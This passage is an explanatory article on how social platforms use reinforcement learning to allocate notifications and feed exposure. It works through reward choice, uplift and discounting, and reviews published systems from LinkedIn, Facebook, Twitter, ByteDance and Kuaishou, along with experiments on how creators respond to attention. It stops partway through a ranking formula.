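# Reinforcement learning for allocating resources among the users of a social platform, and the problem of choosing its reward

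## What does a platform allocate among its users, and why use reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses the results of past decisions to learn how to make later ones. The system receives each result as a number, called the reward, and training shifts it towards decisions that produce more total reward over time. Social platforms use reinforcement learning for some decisions about individual users, such as whether to send someone a notification now or hold it back. These decisions allocate scarce resources, and the choice of reward affects which users get them.

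### What platforms have too little of

Sending a notification takes few resources, but servers and delivery channels can carry only so many at once. Users also tolerate only so many, and that number differs from person to person. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, a paper from LinkedIn, Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) point out that frequent notifications can bring people back within hours but reduce their use of the site in the longer run, because people tire of them or switch them off.

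Exposure means the views a platform gives to a person's posts by placing them in other people's feeds. It is more strictly limited than notifications, because giving more to one person leaves less for others. Meta, the owner of Facebook, explains that most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session, so when one post takes a place near the top of a feed, no other post can have it. Small early differences can also grow. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) describes a simulation in which users reacted to posts at random, so no post deserved its reactions more than another. When the feed ranked posts by popularity, the correlation between a post's early reactions and its later visibility soon reached 0.98.

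Platforms also have a budget for money and other incentives they give users, such as payments to people whose posts attract viewers or vouchers for people who have stopped visiting. Moderators, who review reported posts and accounts, have a fixed number of working hours, so one user's report waits while they deal with another's.

In all of these cases, an allocation today can change the situation the platform faces tomorrow. A user who has switched off notifications cannot receive the next one, and a person whose posts nobody saw may stop posting. Facebook's feed already takes some account of this effect on posting. Meta's list of the feed's predictions includes how likely a user's interactions with a Page's post are to encourage the Page's administrator to share more.

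### Ranking by predicted response

Platforms usually choose by predicting how a user will respond to each option and favouring the one with the strongest predicted response. Engineers build the predictors by supervised learning. They train a model on past cases where the response is known, such as whether a person who saw a post commented on it, and the model then estimates the probability of that response in new cases.

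Feeds work largely in this way. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a light model first picks out about 500 posts for a user, heavier models then make predictions about them, and the system puts the posts in order of a single relevance score. Facebook has more than 100 such prediction models, covering among other things the chance that the user will click, share, comment or go on watching. X follows much the same procedure with a larger pool of posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that the company published in 2025 and found that the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts and scores each with models that predict how the user will engage with it. In simplified form the score is a weighted sum:

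score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight the platform chooses. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on feeds, treats this sum as the core of the ranking algorithm, followed by adjustments such as spreading out posts by the same person.

Both accounts have gaps. Meta's is the company's own description, and X's release leaves out the ranking models, so Bekavac and Mayer could see where predictions enter the pipeline but could not examine how the models make them. X has since replaced much of that code. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the January 2026 version drops hand-built features and uses a model based on Grok, the language model of X's parent company, but still bases its scores on the probabilities of a user's actions.

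Feed ranking is mostly supervised prediction, and platforms reserve reinforcement learning for particular decisions. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Pinterest, states that large recommendation systems "commonly use supervised learning" and that live use of reinforcement learning at that scale "remains scarce". The reasons it gives are that a system cannot easily try out hundreds of millions of items and that rebuilding a working pipeline is expensive and risky.

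### Ranking by uplift

A user's predicted response can be high even if the resource makes no difference to it. Suppose a platform can send one notification today, and none later, to one of three users. The notification would raise A's chance of visiting today from 0.80 to 0.85, B's from 0.10 to 0.25 and C's from 0.30 to 0.50. A platform that ranks users by predicted visits sends it to A, who has the highest chance of visiting after receiving it, even though A would very likely have visited anyway.

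Uplift is the change in an outcome that the resource causes:

uplift = P(visit if sent) − P(visit if not sent)

Uplift is 0.05 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.20 for C, so a platform that ranks by uplift picks C. Uplift is harder to estimate than response because a user cannot both receive and not receive the same notification on the same day. The platform has to compare otherwise similar users or occasions, with and without the notification.

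Uplift as defined here also counts only today's visit. Yuan and colleagues judge that a platform that sent a notification whenever the uplift was positive would almost surely annoy people and lose visits later. LinkedIn's earlier system therefore divided the uplift by the user's chance of visiting without a notification, and sent one only when the result exceeded a threshold. With the numbers above, B scores 1.5, C about 0.67 and A about 0.06. The division favours people who seldom visit, and the threshold holds some notifications back for a better moment, but neither estimates how many later visits the platform will lose by sending a particular notification. Engineers had to find a good threshold by testing values on live users.

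### Maximising return

Reinforcement learning brings the later effects into the calculation itself. Its vocabulary is small, and the notification case illustrates all of it:

- The **state** is what the system knows at the moment of decision. For LinkedIn it included the time of the user's last visit, the number of unseen notifications shown on the app's icon and the number sent in the past day. It should summarise everything in the past that bears on what happens next.
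- An **action** is one of the options open to the system, here to send or to hold back.
- The **policy** is the rule by which the system chooses an action from the state.
- The **reward** is the number that the system receives after each action and that training teaches it to accumulate. LinkedIn's was a visit before the next decision.
- The **return** is the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones counted for less.
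- The **discount factor**, γ (gamma), is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future.

If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return from that step onwards is

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 and one step a day, a visit tomorrow counts as 0.9 of a visit today and a visit in a week as about 0.48. A system that maximises return looks for the policy with the highest expected value of this sum.

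Now suppose C is easily irritated and has a 10% chance of responding to the notification by switching off all alerts, including those about messages from friends, which would otherwise keep bringing C back. Switching them off would lower C's chance of visiting by 0.10 on every later day. The discounted days from tomorrow onwards add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.10 × 9 = 0.09 visits. Sending to C is worth 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11, less than the 0.15 from sending to B, so maximizing return means choosing B.

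The same answer comes out of the Bellman equation, on which most methods of this kind rely. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and E stands for an average over what might happen. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it leads to. The equation replaces an endless sum with a relation between one step and the next.

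For C, an ordinary future with a 0.30 chance of a visit every day is worth 0.30 × 10 = 3.0, and a future with alerts off is worth 0.20 × 10 = 2.0. Sending an alert is therefore worth 0.50 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 2.0) = 3.11, and holding back is worth 0.30 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.00. The gap is 0.11, as before. The platform should compare users by this gap. Sending to A is worth 8.05, far more than sending to C, because A visits so often, but holding back is worth 8.00, so A's gap is only 0.05.

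The result depends heavily on γ. The multiplier of 9 is γ/(1 − γ), and it falls to 5 at a γ of about 0.83, where B and C tie. At any lower γ, the platform would send the notification to C. At γ = 0.95 the multiplier is 19 and sending to C is worth only 0.01. Somebody at the platform chooses how far ahead to look, and that choice affects who gets what even when everybody agrees on the probabilities.

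So far every visit has counted equally. Suppose instead that a visit is worth 1 to A, who finds something useful, −0.5 to B, who loses an evening and regrets it, and 0.5 to C. Multiplying each user's gain in visits by the value of a visit to that user gives 0.05 for A, −0.075 for B and 0.055 for C. C's result is the highest, so C gets the notification.

| User | Chance of a visit without and with the notification | Uplift today | Gain in return, each visit counted as 1 | Gain in return, visits counted at their worth to the user |
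|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10, 0.25 | 0.15 | **0.15** | −0.075 |
| C | 0.30, 0.50 | **0.20** | 0.11 | **0.055** |

The last two columns use the same algorithm and assume the same behavior from the three users, and they differ only in the reward. When the reward is visits, the system sends its one notification to B, the only user whom the notification harms, because it correctly predicts that B will respond. A better predictor or a longer horizon would not have prevented this. The worths of 1, −0.5 and 0.5 are not in a log of visits, so a platform that wanted to use them would have to find them another way.

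### Learning the values from a log

The example supplied all the probabilities, but a platform has only records of what it did and what followed. Q-learning estimates Q from such records, each of which holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It starts with rough guesses for Q. For each record, it computes the target r + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) and moves its guess for that state and action towards the target.

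Suppose one record shows that C received a notification, visited and left alerts on. If the guesses for later states are already right, the record's target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. In another record, C visited and then switched alerts off, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8. Over many records, including those without a visit, the targets average 3.11. Real users differ in too many ways for a table with one entry per state, so engineers train a neural network to estimate Q from the user's features.

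For LinkedIn, Yuan and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from a fixed log of past decisions. They rejected learning by trying actions on users, because users would have to put up with bad policies during training. Q-learning suits the offline approach because it can estimate the value of the best policy from decisions that a different policy made.

The log must contain some variety, though. If the old policy never sent notifications to people like C, the log holds no evidence about what happens when they get one. To provide that variety before training, LinkedIn's engineers had the old system occasionally make a random choice for a small share of users, and recorded the probability of each choice. Even so, learning from a log can go wrong. In a simulation of the notification queue, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 policies on the same data with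 different technical settings, and only 38 earned more reward than the policy that had produced the data. One known cause of such failures, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), is that an offline learner can assign unrealistic values to actions it has never observed.

### Testing a policy on users

Platforms therefore check a new policy with an A/B test, an experiment in which randomly chosen users get the new policy and the rest keep the old one. Because the groups are random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the new policy. An A/B test measures the uplift from a whole policy, while the earlier calculation estimated it for a single notification.

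The test shares two of the reward's weaknesses. It measures only the outcomes the platform chose to record, so a test that counts visits would count B's visit as a success. It also runs for a limited time, so it can miss later effects. If A, B and C stand for large groups of similar users, a three-day test would show a net gain of 0.18 visits per person from sending to C, against 0.15 from sending to B. The gains are equal on the sixth day, and B leads only after that, by a margin that a small test would miss. LinkedIn ran its own test for a week. Yuan and colleagues list that as a limitation and add that effects over something like a year are costly to measure.

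Allocating exposure also makes a new policy harder to test. When the policy moves some people's posts up the feed, it pushes other people's posts down. If those other people are in the comparison group, the test no longer compares the new policy with the old one operating on its own.

### When looking ahead is worth the trouble

Reinforcement learning is harder to build than supervised prediction, and it has no advantage when an action does not affect what happens later. Rawat limits its proper use to cases in which a firm's actions alter later states and rewards are delayed. Facebook's engineers built two checks of this kind into the software they used to train a notification policy. If nothing in the state helps predict the next state, a supervised score is enough. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts reward, estimating the return of each action separately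 is enough. Notifications qualified for reinforcement learning because much of their effect on a user comes long after the decision to send.

Even where reinforcement learning is suitable, firms use it for a small part of a larger system. Rawat found that field uses outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and that few are well documented. In the YouTube system that Chen and colleagues described in 2019, a learned policy nominated videos for a short list, and a separate model ranked them. The system's best-known refinement, which corrects for the page showing several videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% in YouTube's A/B test, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. Rawat cautions that the YouTube experiments never isolated the benefit of planning ahead, and that the gains may have come from correcting biases in the logged data and from spreading attention over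 more videos.

Ben Ayed and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. They used an existing supervised recommender's predictions to simulate users and to calculate the reward, then trained a policy to maximise the total reward over a session, whereas the old model had maximised only the next response. In an A/B test on a video platform, the new policy increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. That is a large effect for this field, but the company's own engineers reported it, and the new policy also differed from the old model in how it was trained. The reward covered only the time until the user left the app, so it did not include whether they came back the next day, which is what a notification is meant to influence.

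## How does reinforcement learning decide who is notified, and how often?

LinkedIn and Facebook were early users of reinforcement learning for notifications. LinkedIn's system decided every few hours whether to send a user the first notification in their queue. Facebook's system decided a day ahead how many promotional notifications to schedule for each user. Both designs are several years old, and LinkedIn has since moved to other methods, but later systems have kept many of the same parts.

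### LinkedIn's queue

LinkedIn's spacing system handled only notifications that stay relevant for hours or days, such as a colleague's work anniversary, and not those that have to go out at once, such as one about a new message. It kept a queue for each user. Every few hours the policy chose SEND or NOT-SEND for the top-ranked notification, which went back into the queue if it wasn't sent. A separate rule sent or dropped notifications that were about to expire, so the policy did not fully control how many a user received.

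The reward counted only visits. Yuan and colleagues mention that engineers could also subtract from it when a user disables notifications, but they did not do so here. Annoying people therefore lowered the reward only by making them visit less. The policy learned from one week of logs, so it could pick up only the reactions that appeared within that week.

The engineers trained a small neural network with Double DQN, a variant of Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning builds its target from the highest of its guesses about the next action, and the highest guess is often one that errs upwards. If SEND and NOT-SEND are both worth 3.0 and the guesses are 2.8 and 3.3, the target uses 3.3. Double DQN picks the action with one network, Q₁, and reads its value from an older copy, Q₂:

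target = r + γ × Q₂(s′, the action a′ with the highest Q₁(s′, a′))

If the older copy's estimate for that action is 2.9, the target uses 2.9. This reduces the overestimation but does not make training reliable. LinkedIn trained all its simulated policies with Double DQN, and most failed to beat the policy that had produced their data. The company therefore needed a way to find the good ones without trying each on users.

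### Judging a policy from old records

Offline evaluation uses the log of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would have done. It gives extra weight to the records in which the old policy took the action the new one would take.

Suppose the old system followed its usual rule 90% of the time and otherwise chose between SEND and NOT-SEND with equal probability. It would make its usual choice with probability 0.95 and the unusual one with probability 0.05. If the new policy would always make the unusual choice in some situation, each record of that choice must be counted 1/0.05 = 20 times. LinkedIn's engineers recorded the probability of every choice so that they could calculate this number.

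The estimate is much less stable for a sequence of decisions. The obvious way to judge a whole week is to multiply the weights of all the decisions in it. Three unusual choices by the old system, each with a weight of 20, give a combined weight of 8,000, so a handful of users can determine the result. A cruder method weights each reward by the current decision alone. Its estimates are stable but biased, because it doesn't account for how a different policy would have changed users' states, for instance by leaving them with fewer unseen notifications.

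Yuan and colleagues proposed a compromise that multiplies the current decision's weight by a second ratio, which is how often the new policy would bring users into the current state divided by how often the old policy did. To make this ratio computable, they dropped features that sending notifications cannot change and sorted the rest into coarse bins. In their simulation, where they knew the right answers, this method had less bias than the crude one and less random error than the full product.

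*Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) later compared the crude method's estimates for six LinkedIn policies with live results. The estimates were all too high, but they put the policies in roughly the right order. The squared correlation between estimated and live results was 0.94 for the number of notifications, 0.90 for sessions, 0.82 for the click rate and 0.68 for weekly active users. Six policies is a small sample, and the agreement was weakest for weekly active users, which LinkedIn treats as the longest-term measure.

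For the spacing system, LinkedIn ran a one-week A/B test comparing the policy that did best in offline evaluation with its earlier uplift-and-threshold rule. Under the new policy, the number of sessions (periods of use separated by at least 30 minutes of inactivity) rose by 0.30%. Notifications fell by 3.49%, and users unfollowed a kind of notification 4.37% less often. The click rate rose by 4.53%.

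Getting more visits from fewer notifications is an improvement by LinkedIn's own standards. Unfollows also fell, but Yuan and colleagues attribute that, and the higher click rate, mainly to the lower volume. Dividing the change in unfollows by the change in notifications gives a fall of only about 0.9% in unfollows per notification. LinkedIn deployed the policy fully. It also valued the time saved, since tuning the old threshold on live users had taken one to three weeks for each new model.

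### Facebook's price on a notification

Volume fell at LinkedIn although the reward did not mention it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control*, describe a Facebook system that put volume into the reward:

R(s, f) = m(s) − εf

Here s is the user's state, f is the number of notifications the system schedules, and m(s) is a weighted sum of two daily metrics, which the engineers do not name. The last term is a budget price, an amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of a limited resource used. In other systems it is often written as λ. If ε is 0.02 and a third notification would add 0.01 to m, scheduling it lowers today's reward, so the policy should do so only if the expected later gain makes up for the loss.

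Reinforcement learning was used because it can account for the later effects of notifications. Liu and colleagues give the example of an inactive user who never seems worth notifying on any single day, but who would become a regular user after several waves of notifications. A system that plans ahead can send those notifications for their later benefit.

Facebook collected its training data by applying one of six set frequencies to each user in a 0.5% segment, with 30 successive decisions per user. The engineers tried discount factors between 0.25 and 0.9 and judged them by live results. At the lowest factor, 0.25, a gain two days away counts for about 6% of the same gain today.

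Liu and colleagues also set ε, the penalty on notifications, and the weights of the two metrics by hand. They started with ε at 0.005 of the daily metrics and ran two or three rounds of A/B tests around that value, until product managers and others accepted the balance between use and computing resources. The algorithm found the best notification frequencies for the ε they agreed on. When they tried rewards without the ε term, each notification raised the metrics by less, and they ended those tests early to prevent further harm to the results. They justify the penalty by the processors and memory that notifications consume. The reward includes no separate penalty for taking up users' attention, so fatigue affects it only if it lowers use.

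### Holding the total steady

Even with ε fixed, the total number of notifications varied because user behaviour and Facebook's own systems changed from day to day. In early tests the total swung by 10 to 20%, enough to set off internal alarms. Retraining could not adapt quickly enough because the training data covered several weeks.

The engineers therefore added a single dial, the "Effective Factor" or EF, which runs from 0 to 1. For each user the system finds the lowest and highest Q among the six frequencies, then picks the smallest frequency that satisfies

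Q(s, f) ≥ lowest Q + EF × (highest Q − lowest Q)

Suppose the options are 0 to 5 notifications a day and a user's Q values are 2.0, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 2.95 and 2.7. With EF at 1, the user gets three notifications, the number with the highest value. With EF at 0.85, the required value drops to 2.85 and two notifications are enough. With EF at 0.5, the user gets one. About every ten minutes, a feedback controller lowers EF if the total volume is above target and raises it if the volume is below. EF stayed mostly between 0.75 and 1, so the policy remained close to the one the network had learned.

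A user may therefore get two notifications instead of three because of traffic elsewhere on the platform. EF also measures each user against that user's own range, so someone whose Q values run only from 2.00 to 2.01, in the same pattern, loses as many notifications as the user above. Cutting notifications first for the user with the narrower range would sacrifice far less reward. Raising ε would do this, but Liu and colleagues found its effect on total volume too hard to predict.

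They tested the system on about 50 million users for each of five types of notification, against rules that staff had written by hand:

| Notification type | Notifications sent | Daily metrics | Metrics per notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0% | +6.6% | +12% |
| 2 | −7.6% | +11.7% | +19% |
| 3 | +0.9% | +17.2% | +16% |
| 4 | −5% | neutral | +5% |
| 5 | +6.3% | +12.3% | +6% |

The last column shows what the engineers call efficiency, which improved every time. It can improve even when people receive more notifications, as it did for type 5.

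For one type of notification, Facebook also divided users by activity. Volume fell by 20.6% for highly active users, 15.9% for the middle group and 10.8% for the least active. A system that responds to uplift would be expected to do this, since the most active users would mostly have come anyway. Which group gained most depends on the metric. One metric rose by 12.3%, 16.5% and 3.8% in the three groups, and the other by 0.04%, 0.03% and 0.11%. These comparisons need some caution because Facebook grouped users by their activity during the test, which the new policy could have changed.

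### Twitter's model of being ignored

Facebook and LinkedIn could both vary what they sent to collect training data. Twitter, now X, started from a log in which nearly all the choices had followed fixed rules, and which did not record when the system sent nothing. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Should I send this notification?* by building an explicit model of users and planning with it.

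The engineers rewarded the system for each opened notification. A system that considers only the current notification will always send it, because the chance of an open is above zero if it sends and zero if it does not. Any reason to hold back had to come from the effect on later notifications, and the engineers found one in the log. Users who had just ignored several notifications in a row were less likely than usual to open the next, and users who had just opened several in a row were more likely.

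Some of that pattern could be coincidence. A person who ignores notifications on weekdays and opens them at weekends produces streaks whatever the system does. So the engineers added a number, κ (kappa), for the fraction of the pattern they believed notifications had caused. Suppose a user normally opens 10% of notifications and the log shows 7% after five ignored ones. With κ = 0.2, in the model, sending those five lowers the chance only to 9.4%. The engineers then solved the model's Bellman equation to find, for each type of user and each streak, the lowest predicted chance of an open that made sending worthwhile.

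Twitter ran several versions for 33 days, changing in some of them the daily limit on notifications per user. The comparison was with its existing rule, which sent a notification if the predicted chance of an open passed a hand-tuned threshold:

| Version | Daily limit | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | unchanged | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
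| Send everything | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| Learned policy, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| Learned policy, κ = 0.4 | unchanged | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
| Learned policy, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

Sending every notification produced the most daily active users. O'Brien and colleagues prefer the learned policy with κ = 0.2 because it did better than the old rule on every measure. That choice seems sensible, but it depends on judging that wasted notifications matter in themselves. If the open rate is total opens divided by total notifications, sending everything under the unchanged limit produced about 2.8% more opens from 16.8% more notifications, so users opened the extra notifications about a sixth as often as the others. Yet the share of users who allowed notifications did not change significantly in any version. A month may be too short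 for people to switch them off, or most irritated people may never do so, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also cannot isolate the effect of κ, because the daily limits differed too.

### Several rewards at once

LinkedIn's next system handled urgent notifications as well as queued ones. For an urgent notification, NOT-SEND meant dropping it for good. Prabhakar and colleagues combined three rewards:

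r = w₁ × visits + w₂ × predicted click − w₃ × (1 if sent, otherwise 0)

The middle term comes from a reward model, a trained model whose prediction of a user's response serves as the reward. Whether a person clicks a particular notification is partly chance. A good prediction removes some of that noise but introduces the model's own errors.

Double DQN, which had worked for the spacing system, failed here. It sent 7.72% more notifications than the supervised system it was meant to replace, while the click rate fell by 7.79% and weekly active users fell by 0.69%. The engineers then added a penalty called conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that have little support in the log. With it, notification volume fell by 1.73%, sessions rose by 0.24% and weekly active users rose by 0.18%. Both versions involved the same kind of choice of reward weights, but the penalty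 made the second rely less on its value estimates for untried actions. In a further test, replacing actual visits with predicted ones raised sessions by 0.35% and cut volume by another 1.44%, probably because people visit for many reasons unrelated to a notification.

Policies trained with the conservative version on the same data could still behave very differently, and adding features made it unstable. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LinkedIn's replacement, a decision transformer, which uses the neural-network design behind language models. It takes as input a user's recent history as a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and learns by supervised learning which action went with which later return. To use it, engineers in effect request a high return, and the model outputs the action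 that tended to accompany one.

The model chooses poor actions when asked for an unrealistic return, so LinkedIn's model also learns the range of returns that is plausible for the user in the current state. Engineers then request a return near the 70th percentile of that range. The model can send a push notification, show a quieter badge on the app's icon, or do nothing. Its rewards are predicted clicks, actual visits and a volume penalty that adapts to the user. Because the model keeps these rewards separate instead of adding them up, staff can ask for more of one after training. When they raised the requested percentile for clicks, the live click rate also rose. The kind of negotiation that Facebook held over ε can therefore continue after the model is in service, and LinkedIn can settle it differently for different groups of users.

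In a one-week test on 2% of users, the new model raised sessions by 0.72% and cut notification volume by 1.68% compared with the conservative Q-learning policy, with no significant change in the click rate. The new model also used far more information about each user than the old method could handle, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the change of method alone.

Because this approach imitates the decisions that preceded high returns in the log, it could in principle learn to repeat decisions that did not cause those returns. For example, a high return may have followed a notification only because the user was going to be more active that day anyway.

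### The push systems of 2026

*A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that ByteDance engineers met on Douyin, a Chinese video app with over a billion users. Logged returns reflect the poor decisions of the policy that produced them. When the engineers trained on those returns, the gain in active users rose at first and then shrank to almost nothing. The gain lasted when they instead calculated returns with the Bellman equation, so that each action's value assumed good decisions afterwards. Their system therefore adds Q-learning back to a decision transformer.

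"Agentic" here means that the system sets its own schedule. A planning model chooses when to consider the user next, up to 24 hours ahead. A small filter then discards unpromising cases, and a model that needs much more computation ranks the possible notifications and decides whether to send one. Events such as a live broadcast by someone the user follows can also start the process. The reward is positive when the user becomes active and negative when the user withdraws permission for notifications. Training used weights between 0 and 1 for the negative part, so a withdrawn permission apparently never outweighed one active day.

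In a 14-day test against a system that planned each user's notifications before the day began, active days rose 0.28%, the number of users who withdrew permission fell 1.91%, and computing costs fell 79%. A decision transformer that ran at fixed intervals did slightly worse than the old system on both user measures. The planning model also spread notifications out, making gaps of under 20 minutes 36% less common.

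Zhang and colleagues report changes among users who received very many notifications or none, which is rare. Bellman returns cut the share of users who received 21 to 30 notifications a day by 6.87%, and the share who received more than 30 by 9.30%, so most people in those groups presumably stayed there. The share who received none also fell, by 4.06%. The system moved people towards the middle range, defined as 1 to 20 a day.

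Kuaishou, a rival video app, uses reinforcement learning in a model that chooses which video or creator to push, while other software decides whether and when to send the notification (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HGenPush*). This generative model produces a short code for a video, piece by piece, much as a language model produces words.

Liang and colleagues argue that training on clicks alone leads to clickbait, so they base the reward on what users do after the click. A video earns 2 points each for a proper viewing, a visit to the creator's profile and time spent in the comments, and 1 point each for a like, follow, share or comment. It loses 2 points if the user soon leaves it, 5 for a "dislike" and 10 for a report. Adding this reward raised the forwarding rate by 7.57% and the like rate by 0.75%. The complete system raised the number of daily active users by 0.181%.

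### Did anyone ask the users?

LinkedIn's paper on its spacing system, Facebook's on its frequency control and the five later papers all measure users' behaviour. None reports whether users themselves thought an interruption was worth it. O'Brien and colleagues at Twitter come closest to admitting this gap when they write that opening a notification does not guarantee that the user gets value from it.

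Several of the systems count objections. ByteDance labels withdrawn permissions "negative experience", and LinkedIn counted unfollows. But these measures capture only people annoyed enough to change their settings, and *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016) notes that phone users rarely do. Kuaishou's "dislike" and "report" buttons record opinions of a video, not of the notification, and only from people who had already clicked the notification.

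Judging notifications by users' behaviour can also make a useful one look like a failure. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a research platform for news newsletters that surveys its readers because many of them read only the headlines and may be well satisfied without clicking. Similarly, someone might learn from a notification that a friend has a new job and put the phone away without opening it. Twitter's model would record that person as having ignored the notification and become less likely to send the next one.

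Researchers outside these platforms have asked people directly, and not all of their findings favour better timing. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people were no more receptive at moments chosen as opportune than at inopportune ones. They said their receptivity depended on whether the content was interesting, entertaining or relevant, and on what it required them to do. If the same is true on social platforms, a system that only spaces notifications out neglects the more important choice of what to send.

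In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, participants went without push notifications for 24 hours. Afterwards, more than two thirds said they planned to change how they managed notifications, and a third reported selectively disabling them. The study contrasts this with an earlier experiment on email alerts, in which every participant turned the alerts back on. Both experiments compared having notifications with having none, so neither shows whether people would rate a learned policy's choices above those of the rules it replaced. A platform could find out by asking random users in both groups of an A/B test to rate the notifications they receive.

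## How is exposure divided among the people who post?

Unlike a notification, a place in a feed affects two people. It gives the viewer something to watch or read, and it gives the creator (the user who posted it) an audience. Creators without an audience may stop posting, so each view also influences what the platform can show later. A feed that ranks posts only by the viewer's predicted response ignores this effect.

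### How ranking for viewers can drive creators away

Suppose a gardener will stop posting unless 100 people a day see the posts. Sixty viewers like these posts best, and another forty like them almost as much as their first choice. If the platform shows every viewer their first choice, the gardener gets 60 views a day and leaves, and the sixty lose their favourite. If it also shows the gardener's posts to the forty, the gardener stays, the sixty keep their favourite, and the forty lose very little.

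Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, describe a 2020 model by Mladenov and colleagues in which creators leave when engagement with their posts falls below a threshold. Mladenov and colleagues looked for the matching of viewers and creators that served users best under that constraint. Yao, Liao and colleagues also cite Zhan and colleagues (2021) to support the view that predicting viewers' tastes is not enough.

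Creators who stay may change what they make. Yao and colleagues simulated five viewers, one with average tastes and four with more distinct ones, and five creators who made small changes to their posts and kept the changes that earned more. The best outcome was for each creator to cater to a different viewer. But two creators competed for the average viewer, two others each catered to one of the distinct viewers, and the last settled between the remaining two viewers and served neither well. That creator would have lost more of the average viewer's attention by moving closer to either of them than it would have gained. When the platform halved the reward for reaching the average viewer, the creators spread out and covered the neglected viewers too.

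Their general remedy repeatedly adjusts a weight for each group of viewers:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−α × the group's average satisfaction)

Here α sets the speed of adjustment, and badly served groups gain weight relative to the rest. In a simulation with 2,000 viewers in ten groups, larger groups were better served when the platform did not intervene. One version of the remedy, which considered more creators for the feeds of badly served viewers, improved average satisfaction in every group. Yao and colleagues also report gains in engagement and content variety from a three-week test on an unnamed short-video platform. Topics that received more views there also attracted more new posts, but the correlation was only 0.2, and a fashionable topic would attract both viewers and creators anyway.

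### Do creators respond to attention?

An experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021 gives much better evidence on this. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports the experiment, which tested how likes, retweets and replies affect the person who receives them. Twitter could not assign this engagement at random without faking it, so the experiment used an encouragement design, which randomises something that makes engagement more likely. For two weeks, Twitter's feed multiplied the relevance scores of a random third of the users' tweets by 16 and left the other users' scores alone. The researchers then compared what the two groups did in the following two weeks.

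Users whose tweets got the boost spent about six more minutes on Twitter than the control group, an increase of 1%. They wrote 1.7% more tweets and gave 1.9% more likes, retweets and replies to other people. The boost covered only about 0.8% of Twitter's active users, so it displaced few other posts. The results do not predict what would happen if everyone got a boost, because multiplying every score by 16 would leave the order of posts unchanged.

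The extra attention was spread very unevenly. Boosted users received 724 responses on average, against 269 in the control group, but the median was 8 in both groups, and the 75th percentile was 46 against 40. People who post often have more tweets to boost, and people with many followers have more potential responders. Attention was already concentrated before the experiment, when control users received an average of 203 likes in two weeks but half of them received three or fewer. A boost that multiplies everyone's scores by the same number can therefore do almost nothing for a typical user.

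The value of one more response also varies widely between users. Dividing the extra minutes by the extra responses gives less than a second of additional use per response, but people who gained hundreds of responses dominate that ratio, and one more may mean little to them. When Mummalaneni and colleagues instead estimated an effect for each user from that user's characteristics, the average was 8.4 seconds. The estimate was negative for at least a quarter of users and averaged 2.36 minutes for the most responsive 1%. This top group typically had older accounts and somewhat more followers than other users, but used Twitter on fewer days. The researchers conclude that an extra response increases use most among long-standing users who no longer come regularly.

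The estimates for that top group may be too high, because the highest of several million estimates will include some that are high by mistake. The boost may also have brought people new followers, and the researchers could not completely rule out that these followers, rather than the responses, account for part of the effect.

Likes may be one mechanism, because they seem to affect how soon people post again. A 2021 analysis of more than a million posts by about 4,000 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening found that people posted again sooner when their recent posts had earned more likes. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18%, or eight hours, shorter when the rate of likes was high. A model in which people learn from likes how often to post fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which they post out of fixed habit. In an online experiment,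 176 people posted memes and received likes that the researchers controlled. They waited about 11% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. In both settings, people with more Instagram followers seemed to care less about each like.

If some creators respond more than others, a platform can take this into account in its ranking. Mummalaneni and colleagues propose a two-sided score, which in simplified form is

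score = P(viewer responds) × (1 + k × creator's expected reaction to a response)

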